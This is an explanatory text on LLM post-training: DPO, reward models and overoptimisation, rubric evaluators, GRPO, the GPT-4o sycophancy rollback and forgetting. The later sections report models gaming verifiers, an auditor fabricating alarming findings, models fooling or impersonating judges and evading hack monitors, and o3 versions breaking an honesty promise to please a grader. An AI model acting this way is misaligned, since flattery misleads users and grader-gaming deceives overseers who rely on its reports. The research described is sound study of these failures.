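DPO measures progress relative to the starting model, so its loss can fall while the assistant keeps agreeing with mistaken users. If training raises the share of corrections from 10% to 20%, the loss on a pair with one correction and one agreement falls, yet the assistant still agrees 80% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for the preferred response to become the more likely one, which is that the difference in reward divided by β must exceed the logarithm of the starting odds against that response. In this example the starting odds are nine to one, and their logarithm is 2.2. A reward difference of 1 is enough if β is 0.1, because dividing gives 10, but not if β is 0.5, because dividing gives 2. With β at 0.5, the best policy still corrects the user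 only 45% of the time.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning pursue different objectives whenever this condition fails. That seems too strong, because in the knuckle example, with unlimited comparisons, both methods have the same optimum, 45%. But their practical warning is sound, because a falling DPO loss does not show that the assistant has stopped agreeing. The developer can lower β, or use supervised fine-tuning first to make corrections less rare.

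### What DPO loses

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. As training changes the model, its own responses become less like those in the set, and nobody has judged its new mistakes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this hurts performance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests, using one reward model for all the judgements, and varied how often the latest version of the model being trained wrote new responses. They ran a parallel experiment on mathematics, with a program checking the answers.

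| Method | Who writes the training responses | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | the starting model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | the policy, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | the current policy | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | the current policy | 75.2% | 58.1% |

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare the model's answers with a reference model's, and adjusts for length. Online DPO gained about twice as much as offline DPO with the same loss function, so most of offline DPO's shortfall came from stale responses. Refreshing the responses every ten steps recovered nearly all of it. Online DPO and GRPO were close overall, and which did better depended on the test and the judge. But online DPO needs something to label the new responses, which usually means bringing back the reward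 model that DPO was meant to remove.

A separate reward model may also generalise better across wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six small language models on the same comparisons in two ways. One used an added layer that outputs a score, and the other used the reward that DPO calculates from token probabilities. The DPO-style reward relied more on particular words and was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. Raising the reward of one response could even lower that of another with the same meaning. For the agreeable assistant, comparisons that favour "Actually, that's a myth" might barely raise the DPO-style reward of "Doctors used to worry about this, but studies found no link". But on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code, the DPO-style reward did as well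 or better.

Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to write correct ones. They trained a model on pairs of proposed routes through a network, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's DPO-style reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model could not produce a single correct route.

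Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants under identical conditions and found that none outperformed the original, which suggests that a developer need not spend long choosing among them. A version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the ranking of methods changed with model size.

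### Overoptimisation

A policy trained for long enough against a reward model exploits the reward model's errors. Measuring this overoptimisation with people would require them to judge responses at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model as the judge instead.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the truth and called it the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, while recording the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose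 and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The second formula does not hold very close to the start. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, best-of-n does best at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 responses. By d = 4, or 24 million responses, the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

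Some of the loss comes from selecting responses partly for the noise in their scores. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and the two have equal variance, a response that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above the mean in true quality. This slows improvement in true quality but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike any in the comparison data. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than readers want.

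Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. Fresh comparisons help because they cover what the policy now writes. If a and b stay constant, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the gold score. The experiment could not capture errors in the labels, since the gold model was right by definition.

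These results come from GPT-3-era models, but later work has found similar patterns. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it overoptimises too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits its results well. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), He, Guo and colleagues trained models on a public set of human preferences. As DPO moved the model further from its starting point, its accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving, while the win rate of its responses against the starting model peaked and then declined. In their GRPO run, reward and win rate rose together throughout, so win rate does not always decline within a normal amount of training. However, DPO achieved higher win rates than GRPO at the same small KL divergence. A developer using DPO should decide when to stop training by judging newly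 generated responses, since accuracy on the pairs can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

Gao's team had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model, and more comparisons raise the limit only slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 increases √ln M by about a quarter. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion weights label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on them. When the labels were noise-free, the formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in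 the peak score, far more than a straight line did. For the smallest proxy, though, plain ln M fitted almost equally well. The study used simulated labels and selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, so the rule is a guide to diminishing returns but not yet a reliable way to set K.

### Does a better benchmark score mean better training?

A developer who doesn't want to train a reward model can download one, but in 2024 the evidence for choosing the most accurate one was poor. RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, measured how often a reward model preferred the better of two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, this score correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained against them.

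*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Other prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

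The new benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, and their results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. The researchers used PPO to train the same starting policy, a Tülu 3 model with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests, with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with average scores close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached on the same kind of data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies, because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy or trained them on different prompts.

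Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. The agreeable assistant's developer would also need a separate set of test pairs, because the benchmark's six subjects don't include agreement with a mistaken user.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

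According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI repeated post-training, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the response. Teams tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate model.

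The April candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small extra signal can have this effect if it strongly favours one answer. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the knuckle claim one point above agreeing with it, while the thumbs ratings score agreeing two points above correcting. Agreeing then gets the higher combined score once the thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. A thumbs-up also differs from a trained labeller's comparison because it comes from the person who made the mistaken claim, who sees only one response and may just be pleased to be told they were right.

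OpenAI's checks before launch gave mixed results. Its offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The small share of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but these tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to favour the same agreeableness as the new training signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

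OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even with good A/B results and only qualitative evidence of a problem. It added sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

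It is still unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a comment collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

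### A reward for goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later found that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

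OpenAI compared the scores of responses to the same tasks with and without words for creatures such as goblins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI does not specify whether this scorer was a reward model trained on comparisons, but comparisons can easily produce this fault. If labellers prefer playful answers, and playful answers often mention goblins, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that mention goblins.

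OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also rose without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. Later training may have reinforced the spread, because the company reused some of its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When investigators searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

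The agreeable assistant's developer could run the same check before training by comparing the scores of replies that differ in only one feature, such as an opening compliment. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

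## Task-specific evaluators: programs, rubrics and model judges

OpenAI did not discover that one of its rewards favoured goblins until it compared the scores of finished responses. But a developer who builds a task-specific evaluator writes down the criteria, so anyone can read them before training starts. For the agreeable assistant, the developer could attach a fact to each prompt, such as "Knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis", and state how a response must use it. The evaluator then scores the assistant's own responses during reinforcement learning.

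### How each evaluator produces a number

A program gives the most dependable score. It can compare a final answer with a stored one, run code against unit tests or count paragraphs, then return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program could grade the agreeable assistant if every reply ended with the label "claim true" or "claim false", but it could not check whether the reply was kind, or even whether the text above the label matched it.

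A rubric needs a rule for turning its criteria into one number. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a separate rubric for each training prompt before training began, with a weight for every criterion. During training, an open model judged each criterion separately and answered yes, partly or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The score is a weighted average:

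rubric score = Σ (weight × value) / Σ weight

Suppose a rubric gives correcting the knuckle claim a weight of 3, a kind tone 2 and useful advice 1. A blunt correction with incomplete advice scores (3 + 0 + 0.5)/6, or 0.58. A warm, useful reply that agrees with the mistake scores (0 + 2 + 1)/6, or 0.50. Those scores are too close if the developer mainly wants to stop the model from agreeing with mistakes. Making the correction a requirement, so that a reply without it scores 0, would widen the gap.

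A model judge can also score a whole response at once. Weng's team asked a judge for an overall mark from 0 to 10, divided it by ten and combined it with the other two kinds of score:

reward = (rubric score + share of program checks passed + α × overall mark) / (2 + α)

The overall mark catches problems that separate criteria miss, such as a reply that meets every requirement but reads badly as a whole. The researchers lowered α from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps because responses to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality as the policy improves. For prompts with nothing a program could check, they left out the program-check term and divided by 1 + α.

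### Group-relative policy optimisation

GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, turns these scores into changes in the weights. It calculates each response's advantage from this group alone:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with the same clipping as PPO. Suppose two of eight replies correct the knuckle claim and get a reward of 1, while the other six agree with it and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correcting reply gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each agreeing reply gets about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

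Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one of 16 replies passes, its advantage is +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. All the tokens in a reply share its advantage, so when a reply fails, training makes its opening less likely even if the opening was excellent.

If all eight replies pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from any KL penalty, such a group leaves the model unchanged. If the assistant corrected the user only once in 1,000 tries, the probability that a group of 16 replies would contain at least one correction is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The developer would need about 63 groups on average, or 1,000 replies, to get one that could change the model.

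Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, but it may produce more partial solutions without producing more complete ones. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on tasks that require a model to combine several operations in one program. On the harder tasks, rewarding correct intermediate pieces raised their frequency from 18% to 36% of rollouts, but the researchers detected no increase in complete solutions. When a model very rarely produces the desired behaviour, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is often a better remedy.

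Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when scores are graded instead of pass or fail. GRPO gives three replies that score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22) as three that score 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the first three hardly differ. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean and multiplied by six, which gives advantages from −0.3 to +0.3 for the close scores and from −3 to +3 for the widely spread ones. In a diagnostic run, this version improved faster and reached a higher peak.

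Small differences deserve little weight partly because model judges are inconsistent. The same team took 100 prompts with checkable constraints, each with 16 fixed responses, and scored every group of responses ten times. With model judges alone, a response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time, so training would have encouraged the same response in one scoring and discouraged it in another. The top-ranked response met all the constraints in only 48.0% of the scorings. Adding the program's checks cut the sign changes to 11.8% and raised the share of top-ranked responses that met all the constraints to 69.5%.

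### What makes a task gradable

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who train one of its models against their own grader, lists conditions a task should meet. Experts working independently from the same information should reach the same answer. Before training starts, the model should already succeed at some attempts and fail at others.

The guide also warns against tasks that a model can pass by guessing. Suppose the assistant reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts at a true-or-false question and guesses in the rest. It passes 60% of the time, and two-thirds of the passes are guesses. Training then reinforces the poor reasoning that preceded those guesses. If an open question cuts the chance of a lucky guess to 2%, guesses make up only about 7% of the passes. The guide recommends using open questions or splitting broad categories into finer ones.

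The guide's worked example combines a program with a model judge. The model being trained answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and a short explanation. A program checks the label against a stored answer. GPT-4o compares the explanation with the policy and a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1. Each part counts for half of the reward, so a correct guess at the label with a wrong explanation earns no more than 0.5. The guide suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

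By June 2026 OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers, and existing users could create training jobs only for the coming months. The platform supported only one model, o4-mini, for this kind of training. The conditions for such training still apply to a developer who trains an open-weight model with GRPO.

The knuckle task meets most of them. Medical experts would agree on the facts, and the assistant already corrects some users. If half the prompts contain true claims, an assistant that disputes everything will pass only half the time.

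### Rubrics compared with reward models

A fixed rubric may not contain the criterion that separates two good replies. If both correct the knuckle claim but one lectures the user, a criterion about accuracy gives them the same score. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) avoids this by having an ordinary language model write the criteria after it sees the responses. The model follows a "meta-rubric", a guide to choosing and weighting criteria. It lists the differences between two responses, writes criteria about them and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then calculates the weighted average, and other programs add or subtract points for constraints such as length.

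Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. The team instead picks one response at random and compares the other 15 with it.

The rubric system averaged 89.4 across four benchmarks that test agreement with preferred answers, using a judge model with 235 billion weights. The best open reward model averaged 84.3, but it had only 8 billion weights. A fairer comparison used the same 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model for both methods. It scored 82.6 as the judge in the rubric system, with no training for that role, and 77.6 as a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons.

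Much of the gain came from the text of the meta-rubric. With the same judge and surrounding prompt, the refined version scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, compared with 85.4 for the experts' first draft. The refinement still relied on about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. Writing criteria from the prompt without looking at the responses gave a score of 86.2.

Malik's team found that benchmark scores predicted the results of PPO training poorly, so testing the trained policy matters more. Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same prompts and changed only the source of the reward. The average score over five tests was 68.4 with a reward model and 71.3 with the rubric system. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell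 by a point.

Weng's team ran a similar comparison on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding the parts of the reward one at a time. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench uses a model judge.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
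| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and program | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The reward model improved writing about as much as the rubric did, so a developer who cares only about prose style would gain little from writing rubrics. The rubric improved the following of explicit instructions more than the reward model did, and programs improved it further.

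Training with rubrics can also harm instruction following. Weng and colleagues compared Rubicon-Preview, a model that another group had trained with a large bank of rubrics, with its starting point, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rubicon-Preview scored higher on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests scored by a model judge (39.2, up from 30.6), but lower on two instruction-following tests, IFEval (82.7, down from 85.4) and IFBench (33.7, down from 35.9). When Weng's team trained the same starting model with its combined reward, all three scores rose. The two groups used different prompts and training settings, so the comparison does not show that missing program checks caused the decline. Developers still have reason to test instruction following after training on rubrics for other qualities.

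### Refusals and written policies

Safety behaviour often needs detailed criteria. A developer may want an assistant to decline a dangerous request briefly, without scolding the user, but still answer a harmless question that sounds similar. Labellers who compare whole responses may weigh these aims differently from one another. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, introduced in 2024, break the desired response into statements such as "the response refuses", "it contains a short apology" and "it judges the user". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and the score is a weighted sum of these estimates.

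OpenAI added this score to that of a reward model trained for helpfulness. The weights depend on the type of request, so refusing can raise the score when a user asks for a bomb recipe and lower it when a user asks for a chemistry lesson. To change the policy, the developer edits the statements and refits a small number of weights, which takes much less work than collecting a new set of comparisons. The method suits rules that a judge can apply consistently. A vague statement such as "the response is wise" would bring back the disagreements that the method was meant to avoid.

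Under rule-based rewards, only the evaluator has the rules, so the assistant has to infer them from its scores. Later in 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models, which trains the assistant to recall the policy and reason from it. A model receives a request and the relevant part of the safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge that also has the policy discards poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. Anthropic later did something similar when it deleted the instruction that had produced its thoughtful refusals.

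During the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge is again given the policy, but it is shown only the model's final answer. OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning could learn to write reasoning that conceals its intentions. For the agreeable assistant, the policy might include rules not to treat a user's confidence as evidence and to correct errors before giving advice. The assistant could then apply these rules to claims about an invoice or a historical date as well as to claims about knuckles.

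The environments used in reinforcement learning, each a combination of prompts, tools and evaluators, also affect how far the behaviour spreads. Claude's earlier safety training had been almost all chat, so Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to environments that trained Claude to be harmless, although the tasks did not require tools. The change improved results on Anthropic's alignment tests.

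This may be because a list of tools had previously signalled that safety training did not apply. The addition takes little work because the prompts need no new answers and the evaluator can stay the same. The developer of the agreeable assistant could likewise put the same mistaken claim into a chat, a document for editing and a conversation with an unused search tool.

### Reward hacking

Policies exploit the gaps in a task-specific evaluator much as they exploit a reward model's errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must find a logical rule that fits a set of labelled cases. The program checked only whether the rule gave each case its correct label. Models trained against it stopped giving general rules and instead listed the label of each case. For a set of coloured shapes, a model might answer "accept shapes 1, 4 and 7" instead of "accept red shapes".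 Testing on new shapes would distinguish the two answers.

Model judges have other weaknesses. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward measured how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The researchers then planted a behaviour in each target and rewarded the auditor for finding it, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

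Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better. The researchers also made half of the training targets innocent, which kept false alarms rare. With innocent targets, as with true claims in the knuckle prompts, a model is penalised for responding the same way to every case. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

An evaluator that works at the start of training may fail later because the policy has changed. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failure depends on the way a rubric is converted into a score. Continuous scores can bunch near the top until they no longer distinguish responses. A checklist may give every response in a group the same result. Deductions for particular faults can be too harsh, and the result of a comparison depends on which other response the judge sees.

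The system reviews the reward every five training steps. A language model examines recent responses and their scores, identifies a problem and proposes several changes to the criteria, the scoring or the way the scores are combined. The system then rescores the same responses under each proposal and adopts one only if it fixes the problem without disrupting scores that were already sound. For example, if responses with invented statistics score highly, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower their total scores, while a direct penalty would lower them more. The trained models scored 2.1 points higher than the original models on writing and 4.8 points higher on role-play, and also beat models trained with four other reward systems.

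Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that subtracting points when a known hack is detected can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Earlier studies had found models that fooled judges with subtle errors or by impersonating the judge. An assistant trained to correct false claims might learn to write "That's a myth" and then give advice that assumes the myth is true.

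When a monitor detects a hack, Hu's team confines the resulting update to a separate set of added weights instead of penalising the hack, and deletes those weights after training. In the team's experiments, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Better protection would be valuable beyond the task itself, because reward hacking in training can make a model misbehave in other ways.

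### Models that aim at the grader

A model can earn a high score honestly but for the wrong reason. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on unit tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points hacks its reward, even though it has no concept of a grader.

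Ordinary tests cannot identify a reward-seeker while the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, creates a conflict between the two. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. They did not put the information in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and answer accordingly.

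They trained two copies of each model. One copy read thousands of memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

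Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader had not worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership assumed that the leadership would share another authority's taste, and changed its style to match. Because the two parties now conflict, that assumption can't explain a change in style. The researchers tested the method on three models, each built to favour a known party, and it identified the right party each time.

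They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and leaders who preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

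Averaged across 14 coding tests, the gap also tended to grow over the run, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not show that the models value reward for its own sake. A commenter on the forum post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, and thought it more likely that, in certain kinds of coding work, the model wanted to solve the task. That explains the 87% but not the 9%, because a model intent only on finishing the task would have broken its promise whatever the grader preferred. Højmark and colleagues count a model as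 reward-seeking whether it seeks approval as an end or as a means. They also acknowledge that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured one party.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, using published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's run was probably much longer and its model more capable, either of which could explain the difference. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though at least one openly documented recipe did not.

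If a model seeks reward, further safety training may teach it only what the grader rewards in the situations that training covers. Højmark's team cites an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. An agreeable assistant that sought reward would correct the knuckle claim whenever it expected a grader to check facts, and might flatter the user when it expected to be graded on the user's thumbs-up.

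Developers also want to know why such a trait spreads during training. Suppose the assistant thinks about its grader in 20% of rollouts, and those rollouts pass 50% of the time while the others pass 30% of the time. Among the passing rollouts, 29% contain such thoughts, so training tends to make them more common even though no criterion mentions them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and hopes that identifying the pressure behind a harmful trait will let developers remove its cause instead of penalising each instance.

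## What else changes: lost abilities and unintended spread

Even after the agreeable assistant corrects the knuckle claim, its developer has to check everything else it does. Training can weaken skills that the new data doesn't cover, such as replying in the format a user asked for. It can also change how the assistant treats users who made no mistaken claim.

### How much each method forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they used the same prompts for both methods. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated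 benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

Training settings affect both how much a model learns and how much it forgets, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on existing abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

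Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model learned to follow checkable instructions, to answer general-knowledge questions or to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team then tested each model on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table gives the points gained on the trained task, followed by the average points lost on the others. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

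| Model and method | Countdown: gain / loss | Knowledge: gain / loss | Instructions: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

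Supervised fine-tuning taught instruction following better than GRPO did, but it weakened both models' other abilities more. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. Smaller training steps reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

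### Why the source of the answers matters

Shenfeld's team attributes the difference to how far each method moves the model. Suppose the assistant corrects the knuckle claim in a quarter of its replies, in many different wordings. The nearest model that always corrects the claim keeps those corrections in the same proportions and drops the other replies. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training instead makes the assistant always give one particular correction, which it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Both models correct the user every time, but the one trained to give a single answer has moved more than three times as far.

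The researchers proved that keeping only a model's own passing answers gives the distribution closest to the model's original one among those that always pass. They also showed that, under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the original model, among those the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, because it moves the model towards whatever answers the writer supplied.

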